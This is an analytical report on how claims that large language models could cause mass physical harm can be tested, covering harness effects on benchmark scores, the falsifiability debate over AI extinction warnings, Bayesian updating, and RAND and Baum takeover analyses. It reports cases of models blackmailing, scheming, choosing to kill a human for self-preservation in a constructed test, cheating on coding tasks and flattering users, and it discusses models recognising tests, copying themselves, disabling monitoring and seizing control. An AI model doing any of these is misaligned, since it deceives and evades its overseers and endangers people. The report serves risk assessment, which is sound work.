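# What evidence would show that large language models could become a serious physical threat, and how to state markers of progress that can fail

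## What exactly is being claimed?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, which introduced many people to such models in late 2022, runs on one. Newer models also write software, search the web and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some researchers and company heads think these systems could eventually kill or injure large numbers of people. Critics reply that there is no evidence for this, or that nobody has said what evidence would count against it.

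Much of the disagreement over whether large language models could become a serious physical threat comes from not specifying the claim. In this report, a serious physical threat is a credible route by which a model's output or actions lead to many deaths or injuries. That definition leaves open which system is involved, by what date, through whose actions, and how many people are harmed. For example, one person may fear that a hobbyist with a chatbot will poison sixty people before 2028, while another doubts that an LLM will ever wipe out humanity. The two could easily end up arguing even though their views are compatible.

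### How a text predictor comes to act

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, the network makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for predicting what comes next. Pre-training produces a base model, which mostly just continues text.

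Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward outputs that people prefer, and reward correct results in mathematics and code, where the answer can be checked. They also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which has greatly improved performance on hard problems.

On its own, a model only produces output for somebody else to use. It can act through a harness, the software around it that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, such as to run a command or open a web page. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the harness stops it. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. *Towards Portable Specification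 of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors reserve "scaffold" for the parts that engineers assemble beforehand and "harness" for the software that runs them. This report uses "harness" for both because the distinction is often blurred in practice.

### Three meanings of "current architecture"

People who say that the current architecture can or cannot become dangerous may mean the bare network (a transformer after pre-training), the model after its later training, which this report calls an "LLM", or the whole system, including the harness. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others.

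A system built on a transformer may be able to do things that the transformer alone cannot. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments with small models on nested brackets and on Sokoban, a puzzle game set in a maze. The researchers wrapped a model in a harness, which in one version was a program that backtracks from mistakes. They then tried to train a second model of the same size to reproduce what the first model and its harness did together. The paper's central claim is that a model may be able to execute every step of a harness and still be unable to represent the computation that the steps add up to. These are toy problems, so the claim should stay tentative, but the result is enough to block the common inference from "a transformer cannot compute this" to "a system built on a transformer cannot do this".

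We should also distinguish the trained model from the bare network. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used. So even a solid finding that pre-training on more text had stopped helping would not show that LLMs had stopped improving.

Changing the system around a model can greatly change its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 on a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, in a second harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights another run, in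 which Astra used the second harness with reasoning effort set to none and still scored 96.7%, 34 points above its score at full effort in the standard harness. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an older model. ARC Prize's two scores are better evidence, because a developer has an interest in such a finding.

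On programming tasks, the effect of the harness seems to be shrinking. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the harness, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 (part of that remaining gap comes from pooling two models). *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds the same narrowing on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, and suggests that it occurs because strong models solve many of the problems even with a light harness. Astra's 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 shows that the narrowing doesn't extend to every task. Where a task is still hard for the model, the harness may matter a great deal, and a poor score in one harness is only a lower bound on what the system can do. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also treats its own one-time tests as a lower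 bound.

The whole-system reading is the natural one for questions about harm, because people deploy whole systems. But a harness can contain anything, including a chess engine or a program supplied by a quite different kind of AI. If all of that counts as "the LLM", a claim that LLMs can do something becomes very hard to disprove.

### Through whom, or through what

The most discussed route to mass harm is misuse, in which a model makes a person who means to hurt others better at it. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more the person can achieve with the model than by other means, such as an internet search. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the middle tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It can reach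 the top tier by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Their report adds that it is hard to judge how far material barriers still hold novices back.

A second possibility is that the system carries out the steps itself, through computers, whether or not a person ordered the attack. To hurt people this way, it has to reach equipment that can harm them, such as a hospital's or a water works'. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. That is a serious capability, but it only covers breaking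 in, and the steps from a break-in to a death need separate evidence. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to slip out of human control altogether, but they drew on evidence published before December 2025, and Astra came later.

Finally, a system might control machines such as robots, drones, vehicles or laboratory equipment. Bengio and colleagues record wide expert agreement that general-purpose AI could not yet do useful robotic work such as housework. But housework requires a lot of dexterity, so it is a poor guide to what AI could do with machines that need little. A model can also reach OpenAI's top weapons tier by this route if, when connected to tools and equipment, it completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat with no human involved. Either this or the case of the expert with a new weapon is enough, so an announcement that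 a model had reached the tier would not by itself show whether the danger came through a person or a machine.

### How many people

Legislators have set the lowest threshold in wide use. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft that a California Assembly committee analysed set the threshold at 100 people, so 50 is a policy choice. New York has adopted the same figure, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's law also excludes some harms, including risks from information that is already public, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

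OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its governance framework, written to satisfy such laws, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That second threshold may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the document. All these definitions include a financial criterion, so an event could qualify as a catastrophe under any of them without injuring anyone.

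Four bands are enough to sort the evidence by number of deaths: dozens, thousands, millions, and extinction. Millions is a separate band because much of what people fear from an engineered pandemic falls between thousands of deaths and extinction. A separate study by the research organisation RAND covers extinction.

Studies choose different bands, so their findings can differ without conflicting. One team might find that a model helps novices towards an attack that could kill dozens, while another finds that no plausible use of AI could kill everyone, and both could be right. For a given system, date and route, the ability to kill thousands implies the ability to kill dozens, so good evidence against the low band also counts against the higher ones. Good evidence for the low band gives much weaker support to the higher ones, because killing a million people may require things that killing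 fifty does not.

### Physical danger and general intelligence

People who make the first claim often also claim that LLMs lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here an AI system that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. How separate the two claims are depends somewhat on how AGI is defined. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several definitions, going back to Gubrud's from 1997, which requires a system usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. A system that meets Gubrud's definition is by definition useful to a military, so little more is needed for it to be physically dangerous.

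Recent definitions of AGI mostly cover only cognitive ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten domains, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) cites an analysis in which physical interaction adds to a system's generality but is not required for it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition confined to cognitive tasks leaves out physical ones such as locomotion. The narrow definition is useful here because it separates whether a system is AGI from whether it is a physical threat. A system could match a well-educated adult in every domain and pose no mass threat, because most well-educated adults could not build a weapon of mass destruction.

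A model can also be dangerous without being AGI. OpenAI's reason for calling Astra "Critical" does not depend on whether Astra is AGI, and a model that helped novices make a pathogen would be dangerous even if it failed at ordinary tasks such as planning a holiday. So a person may think that LLMs will stall well short of AGI and still fear their use as weapons. Someone else may expect AGI to be lethal but doubt that LLMs will ever reach it. Evidence that LLMs are stalling would reassure the second person much more than the first.

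### What evidence does to a claim

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, so that making the observation would count against it. For example, if someone says there is a mouse in the kitchen that will take bait left out overnight, a week of untouched bait would count against the claim. If they say the mouse is so careful that it never leaves a trace, nothing anyone could observe would count against it. People disagree about whether warnings about AI are unfalsifiable in the same way.

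Most evidence falls short of outright refutation, and for that the useful tools are two numbers. The prior probability is how likely the claim seemed before the observation. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule that joins them is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

If the prior probability that the house has mice is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. A mouse would disturb the bait on 60% of nights, and in a house without mice something else, such as ants or a toddler, would disturb it on 3%. Disturbed bait therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60/3, or 20, which raises the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. Undisturbed bait has a ratio of 40/97, or roughly 0.4, which lowers the probability to a little over 4%.

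A neighbour who began at one in a thousand and saw the same nibbled bait would end at about 2%. The two householders agree on how strong the evidence is but still disagree about how likely it is that there is a mouse. Finding bait untouched in the attic would barely change either estimate, because it would probably be untouched whether or not a mouse lived in the kitchen, so the ratio is close to 1. A low score from a model in a poor harness is often similarly weak evidence about what the whole system can do.

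## Can a warning be tested before the danger exists?

Researchers can test a warning about an AI system that nobody has built, but only if the argument for the warning implies something about existing systems that someone who rejects the warning would not expect. Some critics say that people who expect AI to kill everyone have described only the ending and nothing that comes before it, so no earlier observation could count against them. The critics are partly right, because a warning without such implications can't be tested in advance.

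### The charge

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this case at length against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. The "it" in the book's title is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if developers build it with methods like today's, it will have preferences very unlike ours and will kill every human as a side effect of pursuing them. The dispute is therefore about extinction caused by an AI acting for itself, and has little bearing on misuse.

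Barnett and colleagues ask that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory make some prediction about systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes none. They say it would be unreasonable to demand the superintelligence itself as proof. By their account, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or expect systems this capable to be easy to make friendly, and after each surprise the two said their view had allowed for it all along.

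Yet the same essay also tests the theory. Millions of people use AI models every day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data. Barnett and colleagues observe that the theory "would most naturally predict" models plotting to kill everyone, but that we rarely, if ever, catch one doing so. If the theory predicts plots and nobody finds any, it has been tested on existing systems and done badly, so it can't also be untestable. The charitable reading is that there are two theories, a natural one that the evidence counts against and a hedged one that its defenders adopt in response. Much of the dispute is about whether switching to the hedged one is legitimate.

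### Six cases, read two ways

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from existing models in their book's online appendix, from which Barnett and colleagues quote six cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots drove some users to delusion and suicide. According to the appendix, one would expect this behavior if training gives models alien drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness, but not if making AIs nice were easy.

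Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behaviour, since Hitler was a person. They add that it is rare, and conclude that the cases fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives.

*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K.'s line-by-line defence of the book, disputes this. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit, which is hard to explain as a human drive. Almost no ordinary person would start playing MechaHitler because they were told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. S.K. also argues that even if an AI had human drives, keeping it safe might be no easier than it was to keep Germans from embracing Nazism.

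That last point is a good one, but if the danger follows from both alien drives and human ones, then knowing which kind the six cases show does not help to decide whether there is a danger. The cases do count against the view that making AIs nice is easy, but only modestly. People looking for bad behaviour picked them out of an enormous number of conversations, and someone who thinks that models are nearly always nice would expect a few cases like them.

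An observation can support a claim only if its absence would have counted against the claim. It is unclear whether a clean record would have made Yudkowsky and Soares less worried. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as giving AI companies a decent chance of getting chatbot-induced psychosis under control, through patches that push the weirdness "further from view". If persistent trouble supports the theory, but the disappearance of trouble shows only that companies have hidden it, then the trouble is a weak test of the theory.

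S.K. offers a better test. If training gives a model drives that track whatever its developers rewarded, intentionally or not, then a model rewarded for pleasing users should flatter them more than a model rewarded for answers that a program can check. S.K. cites an August 2025 investigation by Tim Hua in which Kimi K2, a model of the second kind, induced psychosis least often. Kimi K2 was also the least flattering model on a separate benchmark, although it graded that benchmark itself. One model is weak evidence, but the result could have contradicted the prediction.

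Many other people would have predicted the same thing. A comment on a forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay points to *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a 1998 paper. The researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise riding away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting the reward. Engineers have known for decades that systems learn what developers reward, and most consider this a bug to fix. Since they would have made the same prediction as Yudkowsky, its success is not evidence that he is right about extinction.

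### Why are there no plots yet?

In response to the point about missing plots, S.K. argues that no known model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model that destroyed humanity today would gain nothing. A model may not try to escape or win unless it knows that it can.

Defenders of any theory can make excuses of this form. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. A theory yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, so when the prediction fails, the theory's defenders can always blame one of those assumptions. Sometimes they are right. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. They worked out where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its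 predicted path, astronomers proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit took a new theory of gravity.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good repairs to a theory from bad ones. A good repair leads to new predictions, some of which come true. Lakatos called a research programme degenerating if its researchers only ever patched their theory to accommodate evidence against it.

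Taken alone, S.K.'s repair can be tested, as the prediction of Neptune could. If models hold back because they are weak, they should misbehave more often as their chances of getting away with it improve, and experimenters can vary what a model has reason to believe about those chances. But S.K. also thinks that leading models probably know when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well in a test may then be harmless or may have recognised the test, so good behaviour doesn't count against the theory, which makes it much more like the Vulcan hypothesis. Experimenters can make the theory testable again by measuring how often models recognise tests, because the results could show that the second assumption is wrong.

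The book also argues, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, that a model's claim to be friendly is very little evidence about its motives, because developers trained it repeatedly until it made that claim. Barnett and colleagues object that one could raise the same doubt about a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The cookies might be a gift or part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should take the idea of a plot seriously without specific evidence for it.

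If friendly behaviour is about equally probable on both hypotheses, seeing it tells us little about which is true, so the disagreement is really about the starting probability. For coworkers, we start from long experience of people who bring cookies and almost never poison anyone. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, so the starting probability has to come from theory, which for Yudkowsky and Soares means an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and humans ended up wanting ice cream. Barnett and colleagues respond that evolution could only adjust the genome, while gradient descent, the algorithm that trains neural networks, adjusts every weight. A commenter on the forum copy replies that developers use a simple update rule and choose what to reward largely by feel, so adjusting every weight gives them much less control than it seems to. I think that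 reply keeps the analogy plausible, but an analogy that needs this much defending can't support near-certainty.

The two sides also disagree about whether there will be an intermediate period in which people can find and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, and that the ideas must work the first time once it is. Barnett and colleagues see a long continuum. They argue that AIs will pass through a stage where they are like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut off but couldn't take over the world, and that people can notice and correct problems during that stage. They cite how much more controllable models became between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

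All the models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 were too weak to win a fight with humanity, so we can't infer from their good behaviour what a model would do if it could win. A gradual rise in capability would give people more to observe. Evidence from intermediate systems would help, if they could succeed at something smaller, such as escaping their developer's control for a week.

### Does the charge cut both ways?

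Some defenders of the warning accept that it makes few distinctive predictions but deny that this is a special fault. In online debates they have compared it to a warning that a dog in a burning room will die as the fire grows and the room gets hotter. If someone thinks the fire will soon go out, the warning makes many predictions that they would reject, and those predictions are coming true. Someone who agrees that the fire will grow but thinks the dog will somehow survive expects the same observations until the end. On this view, falsifiability is a relation between two theories, so if the pessimist can't name an early observation that would separate them, the optimist can't either.

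Critics answer that if someone predicted an asteroid would wipe us out, we would expect them to tell us more, such as where in the sky to point a telescope. A theory detailed enough to make its author 99% sure of extinction should imply something else we could check. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting a single move, but that confidence comes from a long record of grandmasters beating beginners, and there is no such record for superintelligence. The criticism is therefore much weaker against someone who puts the danger at 10% because they don't know what will happen than against someone who is nearly certain.

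Other critics deny that a claim and its negation are equally falsifiable. For example, if Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the claim that he won't return, but his failure to return tomorrow wouldn't refute the claim that he will.

The two sides are using different definitions of "testable". Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, applied it to one theory at a time. No observation by a given date could refute the claim "Some LLM will one day kill a million people". "No LLM ever will" rules out a great deal, so by Popper's standard the sceptic has the better claim. But only an LLM killing a million people would refute it outright, which makes its testability useless in practice. Likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is under each claim, mostly remove this asymmetry, because each uneventful day counts slightly for the sceptic and slightly against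 the warning. Adding a deadline, such as the end of 2030, removes the rest, because either claim could then be shown to be false.

It would still help to know whether the two camps really expect to see the same things today. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI with 106 pessimistic ones, all drawn from opinions expressed by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It used several LLMs to extract the premises behind these opinions and found that opposing sides rarely differed over current facts. They differed mostly over forecasts and over what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risk is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people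 could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and people can agree about today's facts while expecting different results next year. Still, the finding fits the burning room, and forecasters who have tried to measure their disagreements have had similar trouble.

Lakatos's test applies to sceptics as well. Someone who used to say that AGI wasn't coming, and now says it is coming but will be harmless, has also made a repair. In the comments on Barnett and colleagues' essay, one defender of the warning complains that when researchers demonstrate deceptive behaviour, people dismiss it as induced or as a toy example. Such dismissals are sometimes right, but a sceptic who dismisses every laboratory demonstration and also counts every day without harm as reassurance lets no evidence count against their view before harm occurs.

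The theory of human drives needs the same scrutiny. People have lied, cheated, flattered and murdered, so almost anything harmful that a model does will have a human precedent, and it is hard to see what the theory rules out. Barnett and colleagues make a more testable claim when they say that developers make models safer by releasing them, finding problems and patching them. It would count against this claim if several models in a row were each harder to control than the last, although the essay doesn't say how many models or how much harder.

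A comment in the same thread, apparently by Yudkowsky, says that he has sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he decided that its plan to rush ahead with building AI might need safety work. In the early 2020s he concluded that technical safety work would not be finished in time, and MIRI mostly turned to warning people. He does change his mind, then, but both changes were towards more alarm, and it is still unclear what evidence would make him less alarmed.

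### When the test is out of reach

Some true claims can't be tested by the people considering them. On the usual account of the far future, distant galaxies will have passed out of view in about 100 billion years. An astronomer living then who guesses that there are billions of other galaxies will be right but unable to show it. So it is a mistake to infer that a claim is false because it is unfalsifiable. That inference is still a decent rule of thumb against conspiracy theories, because their believers keep adjusting them to escape each new test. Whether to dismiss an untestable claim therefore depends on why it can't be tested.

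People also give up on tests too early. A community that had always lived in an underground bunker could test Newton's claim that all masses attract. The claim would seem strange and impossible to check, because they would see things fall down but never see two objects pull each other together. They could still repeat Henry Cavendish's 1798 experiment, in which he hung small lead balls from a wire, placed large ones beside them and measured how far the wire twisted.

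Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider whether extinction from AI might be a case where no such experiment is available. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The argument they consider for it has four steps:

1. People can't fully specify what they value.
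2. An agent with an imperfectly specified goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources.
3. If it does this thoroughly enough, people die, because they depend on those surroundings.
4. Restrictions won't stop a sufficiently powerful agent, which could manipulate people, build copies of itself, tamper with the restraints or do something that nobody foresaw.

Nobody should test a warning by creating the danger, so the natural alternative is a simplified model. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a rocket. Alice has aimed it at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon moves. In a model where the Moon stands still, the rocket arrives, but this doesn't answer Bob, because the model leaves out the motion his argument depends on. An inaccurate model could still be useful if it included that motion.

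If a simulated AI agent chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of specifying harm. If nothing in the simulated world can be dismantled, the agent has no reason to dismantle it. The model also needs some outcome that stands for extinction and some way for the agent to get around its restrictions. Each of these features makes the model more complicated. To prove anything with it, experts would have to find the agent's near-optimal strategy for a given goal and rigorously show that it is near-optimal. They can do that for simple decision problems and some kinds of poker, but not for the real world, which has all of these features.

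Experiments might avoid the mathematics, but they may require increasingly powerful AI, which is the source of the risk. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the process leading to extinction, if it exists, might be undetectable with current scientific methods.

They suggest this but don't prove it, because they list features that an informative model must have without showing that no manageable model could have them all. Their argument also concerns only agents with the wrong goals and unlimited power, not misuse. Researchers can test whether a chatbot helps novices make a poison without having a superintelligence. Where the argument does apply, neither a toy model in which the AI behaves well nor one in which everybody dies settles what a real AI would do, and anyone who thinks that the process is invisible should hesitate to claim 99% confidence about it. Whether governments should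 act without proof of the danger is a separate question.

Kovarik and colleagues also accept that researchers could split the problem into parts and study each with a simpler model. I think the fourth step is the most promising one to study this way. Researchers can already test whether a model can talk a person into breaking a rule, copy itself to another machine or disable its own monitoring. If many models failed at all of these, that would be evidence against the fourth step for systems of that strength. We still wouldn't know what happens when every step comes together in one very powerful system.

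### What is a quiet year worth?

Sceptics often point out that nothing has happened yet. Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to the claim that LLMs already pose a real threat of mass killing. Call a year quiet if investigators confirm no attempt at mass killing in which an LLM did much of the work. Such attempts would be rare even if the threat were real, so let a quiet year have a probability of 0.90 if it is real and 0.99 if it isn't. After one quiet year, the probability that the threat is real is

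(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.180 / 0.972 ≈ 18.5%.

The quiet year is very weak evidence against the threat. A year with a confirmed attempt would have a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.01, or 10, and would raise the same person's estimate from 20% to about 71%. If the years were independent and the probabilities stayed fixed, the estimate would take nine quiet years to fall from 20% to below 10%. Because the models keep changing, a quiet year with old models is even weaker evidence about new ones.

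Silence counts for much more when the claim makes noise likely. Suppose the claim is that one particular model will sometimes try to copy itself to an outside computer, and that its probability is again 20%. Researchers give the model a thousand apparent chances to do it. If the claim is true, they have a 0.80 probability of catching at least one attempt. If it is false, they have a 0.05 probability of reporting one by mistake. They find nothing, and the estimate becomes

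(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%.

The figure of 0.80 assumes that the model can't distinguish fake opportunities from real ones. If it usually can, and behaves well when it recognizes a fake, the probability of finding nothing might be 0.85 even when the claim is true. The estimate then falls only to about 18.3%, so the researchers learn about as much from the thousand trials as from one quiet year.

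## What would an AI system have to do to kill many people?

Several researchers have started with scenarios in which an AI kills many people and worked backwards to the abilities it would need. We can check existing systems for those abilities without first agreeing on what goals the systems have. But the list of abilities is only as good as the scenarios the researchers thought of.

### Can anyone describe an extinction?

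In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, of the American research organisation RAND, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people seemed too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might use. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, and researchers could describe one long before anyone was in danger. The team counted only the death of every human as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

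The RAND team considered a case in which an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. The blasts couldn't reach everyone, fires in the most fuel-dense places would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, gives three ways an AI might bring about a launch. A government could give the AI a part in the decision, the AI could deceive the people who decide, or it could take control of the systems without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

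Pathogens came closer to causing extinction. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of eight billion, the death rate would have to exceed 99.9999%. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach and kill them. The team could not rule this scenario out, but did not say whether it was likely.

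The third scenario was deliberate overheating of the planet. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for centuries. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It also acknowledges that AI's contribution is unclear, which matters because the hypothesis was about AI.

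Vermeer concludes that extinction by any of these routes would be immensely challenging but not impossible, and that none of them could happen by accident. An AI would need all of the following:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or missile launchers
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
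4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

These requirements can also serve as risk indicators, because people can track how close real systems come to meeting them. The ability to survive without human maintainers is probably the easiest to track. Data centres need people to supply electricity and spare parts and to make repairs, and it would be hard to miss robots taking over all of that work. A model's objective is much harder to observe, since a model that behaves well may have recognised that it is being tested.

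The team examined each method mostly by itself, which makes extinction look harder than it may be. The Sociable reports that they acknowledge a capable attacker might combine methods, so a less lethal pathogen could be enough if nuclear weapons then hit the survivors. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, notes that some past natural events might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

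### What if the AI takes control first?

The Existential Risk Observatory replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. Its more important objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

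The Rotterdam figure understates how hard it is to gain control. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already inside the country and could bomb more cities. An AI would first have to acquire something equivalent, and the number of people killed in the last raid doesn't measure how hard that would be.

One commenter on the essay objected that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, so the critics should name a strategy that works. Another accused the Observatory of changing the question. This commenter said that RAND had deliberately considered only techniques for killing everyone, and that controlling the world wouldn't make nuclear weapons any better at that. Someone replied that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill the other, as happened in past genocides, and that an AI in control would be in no hurry.

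It helps to separate the two routes:

P(extinction) = P(control) × P(extinction if control) + P(no control) × P(extinction if no control)

RAND's calculations about warheads and survivors bear mainly on the chance that an AI causes extinction without first gaining control. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle for an AI at war with humanity, but much less of one for an AI that already governs them. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 1% chance of gaining control, a 50% chance of causing extinction if it does, and a 0.01% chance if it doesn't. The total risk of extinction is about 0.51%, and 98% of that comes from cases where the AI gains control. RAND could then be right about every scenario it studied and still have missed most of the risk.

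This only moves the dispute to the probability of control. The Observatory's support there is historical analogy and some speculation about manipulation and hired help, and it admits that the speculation is hard to prove or disprove. It also complains that RAND's pathogen scenario needs capable robots, when an AI could hire people instead. That complaint seems partly mistaken, because RAND allowed for either, according to The Sociable. Hired people could help start a pandemic, but an AI that meant to kill everyone would eventually have no one left to hire.

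RAND has published separate work on loss of control, though it deals more with preparation than with likelihood. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger safety cultures and secure design. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) reports on exercises about a "robot insurgency". Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, sturdier infrastructure and a response plan written in advance.

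### What would a takeover need?

Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, had already examined control directly. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considers both a single system that takes over quickly and a gradual takeover, in which firms hand more and more of the economy to AI until people can no longer take it back. He lists seven characteristics, basing the first six on a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

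1. Intelligence amplification: the system can increase its own cognitive abilities, for example by obtaining more computing power or rewriting its code.
2. Strategizing: it can plan towards distant goals against intelligent opposition.
3. Social manipulation: it can get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not.
4. Hacking: it can find and exploit security flaws despite human resistance.
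5. Technology research: it can lead the development of new technologies that give it power over people.
6. Economic productivity: it can earn resources, or automate so much work that the economy no longer needs people.
7. Dangerous goals: it pursues goals that would lead to a takeover and a catastrophe.

Baum's simplified model gives the risk of a takeover catastrophe as R = P_T × P_K. P_T is the probability that the system can take over, which depends on the first six characteristics. P_K is the probability that it then does so with catastrophic results, which depends on its goals. Baum warns that the listed characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Unlike RAND, he doesn't require the AI to have the goal of killing people. Systems built to maximise production might automate the whole economy and leave people to starve. RAND's claim that extinction requires intent covers only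 three kinds of attack, so it doesn't rule this out.

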